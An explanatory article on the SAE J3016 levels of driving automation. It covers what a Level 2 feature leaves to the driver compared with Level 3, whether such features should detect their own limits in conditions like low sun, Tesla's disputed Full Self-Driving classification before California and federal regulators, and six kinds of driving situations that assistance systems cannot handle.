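# SAE levels of driving automation, and whether a Level 2 system should recognise the situations it cannot handle

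## The driving task and the six SAE levels

The SAE levels of driving automation are six categories, numbered 0 to 5, that describe how the driving is divided between a car's software and a person. They come from standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A person does all the driving at Level 0, and the software does all of it at Level 5, anywhere a typically skilled driver could drive. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, while the driver watches the road and corrects the car when it goes wrong.

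When a motorway bends west late in the afternoon, low sun can flood the forward cameras of a car with a Level 2 feature switched on, and the software can lose the vehicle ahead. The car may then keep to its lane and set speed while the gap closes. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* quotes an agency statement that in several of these crashes the software "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle".

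People disagree about whether the driver or the software of a Level 2 system should notice when the cameras can no longer see the road. Some say the driver should, because a Level 2 driver's job is by definition to watch the road, the driver can see the sun's glare as well as the camera can, and software that could recognise every situation it can't handle would already be most of the way to Level 3. Others say the software should at least try, because it has the washed-out image, which the driver never sees, and a driver who has supervised an hour of faultless steering may not be watching closely. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a 2026 letter to Tesla, treats a failure to detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time as a possible defect, although Tesla labels the feature "partial driving automation", J3016's name for Level 2. J3016 itself leaves the dispute open because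 of how it defines its terms.

### The parts of the driving task

SAE International gives the name dynamic driving task (DDT) to the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and lists six subtasks:

1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
4. carrying out that response;
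5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals and gestures.

The list leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. The committee based this on a 1985 scheme by J. A. Michon, who divided a driver's efforts into strategic (planning the trip), tactical (choosing a speed, checking mirrors, deciding to overtake) and operational (the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane). The DDT includes only tactical and operational effort, so a navigation program that picks the route automates none of it.

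Monitoring the surroundings and carrying out the response together form object and event detection and response, or OEDR. This part of the driving task failed in the low sun. The car could still steer and hold a speed, but it no longer detected a vehicle that was on the road.

OEDR is also the hardest part to divide between a person and a machine. A Level 2 feature must do some of it, because it has to detect lane markings to follow a lane and the vehicle ahead to keep a distance. SAE International describes this share as limited, since there are events that the feature cannot recognise or respond to, and the driver "completes" the subtask. J3016 does not list those events, and the maker determines them when it designs the feature. In an interview that SAE International published in 2021, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said that her colleagues had worked with professional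 graphics staff to draw the levels but had found no correct way to show OEDR.

The definition of driving automation also requires the system to perform its part of the DDT on a sustained basis, both between external events and in response to them. Ordinary cruise control does not qualify because it holds its speed regardless of traffic. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control do not qualify because they intervene only momentarily. A car with all three is still at Level 0. Systems that only inform or warn the driver fall outside the scale because they do none of the driving and do not change the driver's role. A warning about sun glare would therefore not, by itself, move a Level 2 feature to another level.

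Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its maker designed it to work. These may include the type of road, weather, light, speed, location, or the presence of clear lane markings. One example in J3016 is a vehicle for use only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Each feature has a single ODD, which may combine several conditions, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are met.

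The level alone is a poor guide to how hard a feature was to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because little can get in their way. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is far harder to build, despite the lower number. SAE International therefore asks for both the level and the ODD in any accurate description of a feature.

Fallback is the response when a feature cannot continue, either because a failure stops the system from doing its part reliably or because the car has left the ODD. A person must then take over the driving, or either they or the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has gone wrong, the vehicle might stop where it is or pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights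 flashing.

Low sun does not fit these terms well. SAE International's standard, J3016, expressly does not use "failure" for transient lapses in a Level 1 or Level 2 feature that come from its inherent design limitations. A broken camera is a failure, and in the standard's example the feature displays a malfunction message and switches itself off. If the sun blinds a working camera for ten seconds, that is, on the most natural reading, only a lapse. J3016 describes no message for that case and relies on the driver, who is already supposed to be supervising.

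A person in the car has one of three roles. The driver performs some or all of the DDT, or the fallback, in real time. The fallback-ready user, who exists only at Level 3, need not watch the road but must be able to drive and must be receptive to the system's alerts and to obvious failures in the vehicle. SAE International explains receptivity with a telephone: a person can become aware that it is ringing without having monitored it beforehand. A passenger has no part in operating the vehicle, even when sitting in the driver's seat. (Separate terms cover people who drive, assist or dispatch a vehicle from a distance.)

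These roles describe what people are expected to do, whether or not they do it. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, and a fallback-ready user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. Finding out whether people generally do what their role requires takes experiments and crash data.

### One motorway trip at six levels

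Suppose a commuter leaves a house in town, joins the motorway, sits in a traffic jam, drives into low sun when the jam clears, and takes an exit near home.

At Level 0 the commuter does all of this. If a car ahead brakes and the commuter reacts late, automatic emergency braking may apply the brakes, but it does not take over any of the driving task.

A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle in front. The driver still steers, watches the road, and brakes if the gap shrinks in a bend.

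At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed at the same time. On a clear stretch the commuter may have nothing to do with hands or feet for many minutes, but the scale still counts the commuter as the driver. When glare blinds the cameras, the commuter has to see the car ahead and brake, with or without an alert. Wendling made this point to SAE International about Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 feature. Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so it uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

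A Level 3 feature lets the commuter stop watching the road, though perhaps for only part of the trip. A typical one works in dense motorway traffic. Once the commuter switches it on in a jam, the software performs the entire DDT. At Level 3 and above, this software is called an automated driving system (ADS). When the jam begins to clear, the car is about to leave its ODD. The ADS must recognise this and issue a request to intervene, an alert telling the commuter to take over promptly, and it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. It must issue the same request if low sun takes the car outside its ODD during the jam. If the commuter does not respond, the vehicle may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on, which SAE International counts as a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS.

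With a Level 4 motorway feature, the commuter can sleep from the slip road to the exit. Shortly before the exit, the car may sound an alert because somebody will have to drive the last few streets, but safety does not depend on the commuter responding. If the commuter stays asleep, the system performs the fallback itself and parks the car somewhere safe. It would do the same if glare stopped the sensors from working. Level 4 also includes vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat, such as Waymo's robotaxis. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses these robotaxis as the current example to explain the step up to Level 5.

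A Level 5 system drives the whole trip from door to door, with no design limits on place, weather or time of day. It must handle any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage, such as low sun. It may pull over and wait where a person could not reasonably drive either, such as in a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice.

The same car could operate at several of these levels in one journey, using adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, all on much the same hardware. The level applies to whichever feature is on at the time, so "a Level 2 car" is strictly a car with a Level 2 feature. The table shows how SAE International's scheme divides the work.

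| Level and name | Steering and speed | OEDR | Fallback | ODD | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Limited | Driver |
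| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

Wendling told SAE International that the committee was trying to draw "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5. The OEDR column of the table shows that division. Steering and speed control look the same at Level 2 and Level 5, which partly explains why a passenger, or even a driver, can mistake one for the other.

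### What kind of document J3016 is

J3016 is a voluntary standard that imposes no requirements, though people often speak of it as a set of rules that a car could pass or break. SAE International describes it in the text as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". A critic may correctly say that a feature is not Level 4 because it sometimes depends on a remote person to perform the fallback, but may not call it "non-compliant" or "unsafe" on that ground, because the definitions carry no judgement about performance. Wendling called J3016 a convention, one that "could be other than it is".

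The maker assigns a feature's level. According to SAE International, no complete test or set of tests could establish the level, because it expresses the maker's design intention about which jobs the system does and which are left to the user. Two cars might behave identically for a thousand miles and still belong to different levels if one maker has told its customers to watch the road and the other has told them they don't need to.

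A feature keeps the level its maker designed it for, even if it performs poorly. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because it encounters one road it cannot handle. A prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile, and SAE International says it is incorrect to classify such a car as Level 2.

This is sensible because a person getting into a car needs to know what to do, and only the maker can settle that in advance. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes naming a level and an ODD as a promise from the developer to the public about what the feature can do.

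Wendling expected liability and complaints from competitors to discourage makers from promising too much by selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3. Those pressures do much less to discourage a maker from promising too little. J3016 does not prohibit a company from selling a very capable feature as Level 2 and leaving the customer with the duty to catch whatever it misses.

Each level names a separate arrangement of roles, and the levels do not rank systems by merit. SAE International rules out fractions such as 2.5 or 4.7 because they would make it unclear who is doing what. Carmakers and suppliers still use "Level 2+" for more capable Level 2 features, although Wendling told SAE International that "there is no such thing as Level 2-Plus"; a person either has to keep paying attention or does not.

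The standard also discourages the words "autonomous" and "self-driving" because people use them for everything from steering assistance to a car with nobody in it. Tesla itself classifies its Full Self-Driving feature as Level 2, though the name suggests a higher level.

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels, treats the elements of each level as minimum capabilities, not maximum ones. A Level 2 feature has to steer and control speed, but it may do more. Its maker could add limit detection, meaning software that recognises when the feature is in, or approaching, a situation it cannot handle. The feature would stay at Level 2 as long as the design left the driver to supervise. J3016 therefore allows limit detection at Level 2 but does not require it, so any obligation to include it would have to come from another source.

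### From the German levels to the 2021 edition

Before SAE International had published anything on driving automation, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) defined a set of levels in a study by T. M. Gasser and colleagues on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE International's task force discussed the study with the institute and largely adopted its levels. The task force added a sixth level, full driving automation, and supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task and the minimal risk condition. SAE International published the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. The international association of carmakers, OICA, then also adopted the BASt levels and aligned them with the SAE version, including the sixth level.

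Later editions have changed the explanations far more than the scale. The September 2016 revision kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of 2014 but clarified the text (SAE International, 2016). It also replaced "driving mode", the first edition's term for the conditions in which a feature works, with "operational design domain", because the earlier term left out too many of those conditions. SAE International revised the standard again in June 2018. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) interpret these editions as a record of what the field was learning, and note that hybrid visions of driving automation have been hard to fit into the standard.

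The April 2021 edition was the first that SAE International and ISO wrote jointly. Much of the new material concerns people who help a vehicle from a distance, which Wendling described as one of the thorniest issues the group faced. She gave the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in an operations centre steers it past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the vehicle is at Level 3. If that person instead sends instructions and the vehicle makes the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is at Level 4.

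ISO published a technically equivalent text in August 2021 as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. The German standards institute, DIN, lists a project to revise it, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, as having begun in August 2023, with the planned number ISO/SAE CD TS 22736 ("CD" stands for committee draft). In September 2026 the British standards body BSI still listed the 2021 text as "Current, Under Review", so the definitions of April 2021 were still current then.

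## What Level 2 leaves to the driver and Level 3 gives to the system

J3016 includes a table of the jobs that the person and the software have at each level. At Level 2, the software has two jobs, neither of which involves noticing trouble: it steers and controls speed, and it switches off immediately when the driver asks.

The Level 3 list is much longer. The ADS permits engagement only within its ODD and, once engaged, performs the entire driving task. It also determines whether the car is about to exceed the limits of the ODD or the ADS itself has failed, and in either case it issues a timely request to intervene. It switches off an appropriate time after that request, or immediately if the user asks. A feature is Level 3 only if its maker designed it to do all of this.

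| Job | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether conditions suit the feature | Driver | User chooses to engage, but the system refuses outside its ODD |
| Steering and speed | System | System |
| Noticing and responding to events on the road | Driver, with limited help from the system | System |
| Noticing that the car is about to leave the ODD | Driver | System, which issues a request to intervene |
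| Noticing that the automation has failed | Driver | System, which issues a request to intervene |
| Noticing a serious fault elsewhere in the car | Driver | User, if the fault is evident |
| Taking over | Driver, immediately, whenever necessary | User, in good time after a request or an evident fault |

At Level 2, the driver is responsible throughout the trip for deciding whether conditions suit the feature, and for switching it on or off accordingly. A commuter who leaves it on as the motorway turns into low sun has therefore made a choice about the operational design domain (ODD), probably without thinking of it as one. In an information request to Tesla about Full Self-Driving, NHTSA wrote that a driver may not be aware of being responsible for selecting the ODD. The agency planned to consider whether the system gives drivers enough feedback to decide, in real time, "when the capability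 of the system has been exceeded".

Rain or worn paint can come and go within seconds, so SAE International leaves it to the Level 3 system to determine when a change in conditions calls for fallback. The answer is not always obvious, as with ten seconds of low sun. One example in J3016 is a motorway feature whose ODD includes clearly visible lane lines. On a short stretch of worn road, the feature keeps driving by other means, such as using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it issues a request to intervene.

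### Watching the road and waiting for an alert

SAE International distinguishes four things that a person or machine might monitor: the user, the driving environment, the vehicle's performance, and the performance of the driving automation. A Level 2 driver is responsible for the last three. Under clause 3.18.4, the driver monitors the automation's performance at Levels 1 and 2, for instance by checking that adaptive cruise control keeps a proper gap in a bend. From Level 3 upwards, the automated driving system (ADS) monitors its own performance.

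In J3016's terms, a Level 3 user only has to be receptive and does not monitor anything. Clause 3.22 defines receptivity as the ability to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. If a front tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic, the user should feel the car pull to one side and take over, with or without a request from the ADS. If the glass drops out of a door mirror on an open motorway, the user need not notice under J3016, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect how the ADS drives.

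Clause 3.18 applies the same distinction to drivers at the lower levels. A driver using adaptive cruise control should watch both the road and the feature, and should not wait for an alert before responding. The example is from Level 1, but a Level 2 driver supervises in the same way. A driver who pays attention only after an alert has taken on the Level 3 role, even though the car's maker may not have designed the software to give alerts.

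A driver who is monitoring in this sense decides when to look at the road and need not watch it constantly. SAE International accepts that drivers tune the radio or adjust the heating while still checking the road often enough to drive competently.

Even at Level 3, the alerts do not cover everything. Koopman (2021) explains in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* that a Level 3 user does not have to catch objects the ADS misses while it is working normally, despite a common belief that they should. But an "evident" vehicle fault may come with no warning, and what is evident to an automotive engineer may mean nothing to an ordinary driver. Koopman, who works on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has seen people drive with a completely flat tyre, apparently without noticing. A person absorbed in a film is even less likely to notice.

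### Neither required nor forbidden

Two notes in J3016 come closest to the question of whether a Level 2 feature should recognise its limits.

According to the note to clause 5.3, a Level 2 driver has to supervise because the feature's OEDR is limited. Recognising an event and responding to it are separate abilities, so a feature might identify a construction zone but be unable to drive through it. It could then at least alert the driver, but SAE International does not say that it should. The note relies on the driver whether the feature cannot recognise an event or cannot respond to it.

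Note 1 to clause 5.4 states that all Level 3 and Level 4 features, unlike Level 1 and Level 2 features, monitor and enforce their ODD limits while they are on, and prevent operation outside the ODD. A strict reader could take this to mean that Level 2 features never do this, and that a feature that did would no longer be Level 2.

That reading is weak. The contrast is with "all" Level 3 and 4 features, so some Level 2 features may do the same, and J3016 treats the elements of each level as minimum capabilities. The strict reading would also leave some existing products without a level. Koopman (2022) notes in *What Happens After The Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?* that some carmakers restrict their Level 2 features to particular roads, and criticises J3016 for making such restrictions "totally optional". These features enforce part of their ODD, which would disqualify them from Level 2 under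 the strict reading, and they cannot be at Level 3 because they do not perform the whole driving task.

Some Level 3 features can bring the car to a safe stop by themselves when there is a clear shoulder beside the road, but not when there is none. Under J3016, this ability does not make a feature Level 4, because the user must still be ready to take over in the other circumstances. By the same logic, a Level 2 feature that detects some of its limits does not become Level 3.

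Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen's American arm reached the same division of labour in a joint research project that began in 2013. Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, describes how they worked out what one traffic-jam feature would need at each level. In their scenario, a car on a straight road meets something outside the ODD, such as a disabled vehicle or debris fallen from a truck.

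At Level 3, the sensors have to detect when the car is approaching the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), and the car has to alert a driver who is not watching the road early enough for them to take over. At Level 2, the automation "does not have to recognize this issue", because the driver is monitoring the road. Its sensing only has to be predictable and repeatable, which presumably helps a driver learn where it tends to fail.

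The carmakers required that the Level 2 design not encourage the driver to stop watching for objects and events. They therefore left limit detection optional, but a carmaker that added it would have to avoid suggesting to drivers that the car will always warn them. Tellis also shows that the step to Level 3 is large. Level 3 needs the same sensing as Levels 4 and 5, except that it does not have to find a safe place to stop, and the means of bringing an inattentive driver back "requires invention".

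### Three features put to the test

Suppose a Level 2 feature meets 100 situations it cannot handle and warns the driver in time in 95 of them. The driver still has to catch the other five. Because the driver cannot know in advance which five those will be, they have to watch the road the whole time, and the feature is Level 2. If the maker raises the number of timely warnings to 99, the driver has to act unprompted less often, but their role is the same.

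Even a score of 100 would not by itself make a feature Level 3. A Level 3 system handles every ordinary event within its ODD without help, whereas a feature could warn of everything and handle very little. The warnings would also have to come sooner, because half a second's notice may help a driver who is already watching the road but is useless to someone reading a newspaper. Finally, the maker would have to tell users that they need not keep watch, because SAE International determines the roles from both the system's design and the instructions to the user.

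That last condition makes some features hard to classify. A feature might handle everything within its ODD and give ample warning before leaving it, while its maker still tells the driver in the manual to supervise. J3016 defines an ADS as hardware and software that are together capable of performing the entire driving task, and this feature seems to fit. Yet J3016 leaves the driver's role for the maker to assign, and this maker has assigned a Level 2 role. Defining a feature by capability and defining it by intent can therefore give different results, though they rarely do for features that are far from perfect.

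A hands-free Level 2 feature still leaves the driver responsible for noticing when action is necessary, even though it looks like Level 3. Taking their hands off the wheel changes how quickly they can act, but not that responsibility. In an example from J3016, a Level 2 parking feature moves a car into a space while the driver stands nearby, holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog walks into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops. The feature is Level 2 because it relies on the driver to detect the dog.

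Hands-free cars usually add closer observation of the driver. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Driver Assist Features Not a License to Snooze Behind the Wheel*, which sets out US carmakers' principles for Level 2, recommends considering cameras inside the car, particularly for hands-off features. Under these principles, if the driver is not paying enough attention, the car should issue escalating warnings and then switch the feature off or come to a safe stop. This monitoring is separate from limit detection, since the camera may detect that the driver is looking at a phone while the software fails to detect a stationary lorry ahead. A carmaker could add limit detection too, and the feature would stay at Level 2 as long as the driver still had to supervise.

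A Level 3 feature that drives in motorway jams may encounter a jam with a crash at the front. Koopman notes that such a scene may include debris, emergency workers and dazed victims walking through the traffic. In the example SAE International gives in J3016, the ADS cannot continue, so it issues a request to intervene, and the user takes over and drives around the crash. The example seems to describe leaving the ODD, but the accompanying diagram illustrates a system failure. In both cases the ADS has to recognise that it cannot continue.

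Software that recognises crash scenes from farther away gives the user more time, but the feature stays at Level 3 because a person still performs the fallback. It would be at Level 4 only if the maker designed it to reach a safe stop by itself whenever one was necessary. If the software drives up to a fire engine without recognising it, the feature is still at Level 3, but the ADS has failed at its own task. When a Level 2 feature does the same thing, it may have performed every task assigned to it, and the failure is the driver's.

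Better limit detection therefore does not change the level in any of the three cases, because the level depends on what the maker intends, not on test results. This is useful to a buyer who needs to know whether to watch the road, but less useful to a regulator who has to decide whether to believe the maker.

### Tesla's letters to California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) faced that decision in late 2020, when Tesla was testing City Streets, a feature that let its cars steer themselves through towns, with a small group of drivers. The feature was part of the package Tesla sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), and the trial version became known as FSD beta. California required permits for autonomous vehicles but not for driver assistance, so the level determined whether Tesla needed a permit.

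Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, wrote to the department on 20 November 2020. PlainSite, a website that collects legal documents, released the correspondence in March 2021. As Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports, the letter listed things that the software could not recognise or respond to:

- stationary objects and debris on the road;
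- emergency vehicles;
- construction zones;
- large uncontrolled junctions where traffic comes in from several directions;
- occlusions, where something blocks the view;
- bad weather;
- complicated or adversarial vehicles in the car's path;
- unmapped roads.

Williams followed J3016 closely in the letter, calling the feature's OEDR limited and concluding that the driver kept responsibility for that part of the driving task. Williams also told the DMV that drivers could not rely on alerts, and that the car would sometimes need them to intervene but give no alert. The maker thus plainly acknowledged that a Level 2 feature does not detect all of its limits.

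In a question reproduced by EV Pulse, the department then asked which of the listed limitations would remain when Tesla released City Streets to the general public. Tesla replied on 14 December that it expected the functionality to stay largely unchanged. The Deep Dive quotes Tesla as saying that it did not expect "significant enhancements in OEDR" or other changes that would shift responsibility for the whole driving task to the system. The final release would therefore also be Level 2. Electrek pointed out that this fitted badly with the public promises of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who had been predicting Level 5 by the end of the year.

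The DMV raised the contradiction with Tesla in a call on 9 March 2021. According to the memorandum of the call (California DMV, 2021), Tesla's CJ Moore answered that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. To move to higher levels, the cars would need to drive about one or two million miles per driver interaction. The trial then involved 824 vehicles, 753 of them driven by employees, which had covered just over 153,000 miles in total with the feature. This was less than a sixth of one million miles, so Tesla could not yet have shown that it met the target even if no driver had ever intervened.

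In Moore's answer, a feature's level depends on how reliable it is, but under J3016 the manufacturer assigns the level according to the feature's design. The critics of Tesla's classification based their argument on this difference.

### The reply from Widen and Koopman

Koopman (2021) argued in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?* that Tesla was either deploying a Level 2 feature or testing a Level 4 feature with human drivers as a precaution, and could not do both with the same feature. The instruction to pay attention at all times does not show which it was doing, because it applies equally to the owner of a Level 2 car and to the test driver of a Level 4 prototype.

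Later that month William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021) that FSD beta belonged at Level 3 or 4. They set out their reasoning in a shorter JURIST article, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021).

They started from clause 8.2 of J3016, under which a feature's level follows its "production design intent", even in a supervised prototype. As evidence of intent, they used Tesla's own sales description, in which Tesla said it had designed the system for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". They compared the description with the definition of Level 4 phrase by phrase. They matched "almost all circumstances" to an ODD that is wide but still limited, and "no action required"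 to the system performing both the entire driving task and the fallback. If Tesla meant drivers to perform the fallback, the feature would be at Level 3, which California also regulated as autonomous.

If this argument is right, the list in the November letter is much less persuasive. A Level 4 prototype may also fail to recognise fire engines, which would make it a bad prototype. The two authors noted in JURIST that a vehicle can qualify as Level 4 without being competent or safe.

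They also looked for what Tesla had left open in its letters. In the November letter, Tesla described the feature's current capabilities and said little about its intent. In the December letter, it classified a "final release" to the general public, but it might keep the feature in beta indefinitely. They found no unambiguous statement that the beta itself was Level 2, and thought any such statement would be wrong.

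This would have caused a problem for Tesla in California, where only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees could test autonomous vehicles. A designee drives the manufacturer's vehicle, but Tesla's customers were driving their own. Widen and Koopman therefore argued in JURIST that the programme could not count as testing and was a deployment for which Tesla appeared to have no permit.

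The argument is clearly right that present incompetence does not put a feature at Level 2. It is weaker when it applies the sales description to the feature that people were actually driving. The same description said that use without supervision lay in the future and depended on reliability "far in excess of human drivers" and on regulatory approval. SAE International assigns levels to features, and City Streets was at least arguably one feature and the unsupervised system another that Tesla hoped to build later. Tesla's December letter supports this view because it describes what Tesla intended for the production version of City Streets, and clause 8.2 makes that intention decisive. The letter also placed features at Level 3 and above in the future. Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never* highlighted the words "will follow" but remarked that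 they gave no idea how far Tesla had got.

But over-the-air updates make it hard to say where one feature ends and the next begins. If Tesla improves the same software under the same name every few weeks, with a driverless car as the stated goal, then it is hard to distinguish a beta tester from a test driver. J3016 has no rule for deciding when an updated feature counts as a new one. Tesla's label was defensible based on the letters but doubtful based on the advertising, and the standard does not specify which is better evidence of intent.

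The lawyer Bryant Walker Smith reached a conclusion close to Widen and Koopman's without relying on the levels. Under California law, the test is whether a vehicle has the capability to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021), Smith argued that FSD had that capability but not the capability to do it safely, which was why Tesla needed the human drivers and why the state's testing rules applied.

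### The classification since 2021

The DMV did not accept these arguments at first. After watching several demonstrations and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley, it concluded that FSD beta was at Level 2. It explained this in a January 2022 letter to Lena Gonzalez, a state senator who had asked about videos of dangerous driving. According to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*, the department had found at a demonstration in November 2020 that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". Smith thought that a car driving unsafely without a person was still driving, and was therefore a test vehicle, but the department took the unsafe driving as evidence that the car was not autonomous. The department also said in the letter that it was revisiting the decision.

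No reclassification followed, and California tied its rules more tightly to the levels. In April 2025, the California DMV (2025) published draft regulations that define an autonomous vehicle as one capable of performing the driving task without a person's active control or monitoring, and then equate this with Levels 3, 4 and 5 of J3016. The definition therefore combines a test of capability with a test of design intent, and a car could in principle pass only one of them.

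Regulators have instead challenged marketing that doesn't match the Level 2 label. Koopman warned in September 2021 that insisting the system was Level 2 would expose Tesla to complaints about its advertising, since customers might believe they had bought something more. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's decision that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) states that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them this way, and still cannot. Tesla had by then changed the name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The department held Tesla to its own classification and faulted it for suggesting to customers that the feature was something else.

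In a 2025 letter to Tesla, NHTSA, the federal regulator, similarly objected to messages that recommended the feature to people who might be unable to supervise it continuously, or that implied it could run safely without continuous monitoring, because such messages are inconsistent with a Level 2 system. NHTSA also cited a public statement from 8 August 2025 that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention". The feature's formal level has not changed, and Tesla was still calling it partial driving automation in 2026.

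Widen and Koopman no longer want J3016 used for this purpose. They proposed in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (2022) that the law should distinguish test platforms from production vehicles. Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, suggested a simpler test that anyone could apply by watching the car from the pavement. A feature that keeps to one road, even if it changes lanes, would be Level 2. One that can also turn at a junction or take a slip road would be Level 2+, and the law would treat it like Level 3. Under this test, Tesla's City Streets feature would have been Level 2+ from its first day, regardless of what Tesla intended.

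## Kinds of situation a driver-assistance system cannot handle

Tesla's 2020 list for California included unmapped roads, bad weather and stationary objects, each of which a car would have to recognise in a different way. The map shows when a road is missing from it. Heavy rain spoils the camera image. A stationary lorry may be clear in that image even though the software has no instruction to brake for it. These are all unhandled scenarios, meaning situations in which the feature would not act safely on its own. There are at least six kinds, and whether a Level 2 feature should recognise an unhandled scenario may depend on which kind it is.

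### Six kinds of unhandled scenario

A component fault means that part of the car or its automation no longer works as designed. In an example from SAE International, a Level 2 feature is on in stop-and-go traffic when a brake caliper malfunctions, making the car pull slightly left whenever it brakes. The driver notices the drift and either steers back or switches the feature off.

The car may also leave the operational design domain (ODD) in a way that can be detected from its position on a map, its speed or the time of day. For example, a driver might leave a motorway feature on along the slip road, and the car might then run through a stop sign in the town beyond. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on hazards in cars that are working as designed, uses a similar case. Detecting this from the car's position requires an accurate map. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering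 and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US regulator NHTSA, lists out-of-date maps among the possible reasons a system has the wrong road type.

Sensing is degraded when light, weather or dirt leaves intact sensors with too little information, even though the car is on a suitable road. Low sun does this to a camera. Spray from a lorry can do it to a radar, because a film of water on the antenna may block part or all of the signal, as Becker and colleagues point out. If the maker's ODD requires clear weather, thick fog also takes the car outside the ODD, but this kind of exit can't be identified from a map.

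A known design gap is a situation that the sensors can register but the maker knows the feature does not handle. The usual example is a stationary vehicle in the path of a car travelling at motorway speed. Radar also picks up signs, bridges and parked cars, and a car that braked for all of them would brake constantly, so designers have often made adaptive cruise control ignore objects that are not moving. Such a feature may follow a van until the van swerves around a broken-down car, and then continue towards that car.

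An unforeseen object or event is one that no requirement, training example or test covered during development. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign, which the system cannot process properly because nobody put it in the specification.

In a confident misreading, the software misinterprets the scene while its internal signals remain the same as in normal driving. ISO 21448 describes an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a motorway road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. With the opposite error, the system would ignore a real vehicle. A lane-keeping feature can also follow lines left over from roadworks and steer the car out of its lane while all its measurements appear normal.

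These kinds of situation overlap, because "known" and "unforeseen" describe what the maker knew, whereas a misreading concerns what the software computed. If nobody trained the software on mattresses, it may produce an uncertain result for a mattress in the road, or it may classify the mattress as clear road with full confidence. Limit detection can use an uncertain result, but it cannot catch a confident misreading unless data from another sensor conflicts with it.

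### System failures and lapses under clause 3.17

J3016 makes only one distinction among these six kinds, between a system failure and a transient lapse. In clause 3.17, SAE International defines a failure as a malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. A transient lapse that comes from the inherent limits of a Level 1 or 2 design is not a failure unless it otherwise has that effect.

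Therefore, only a component fault is clearly a system failure. J3016 treats leaving the operational design domain as a separate event, whether or not anything has broken. The other four kinds of situation are normally lapses.

Degraded sensing can be hard to classify, because the clause does not specify how long "transient" is. A lens caked in road salt for an hour keeps the feature from working reliably on a sustained basis, but it would be odd to call the salt a malfunction or an inherent limitation of the design.

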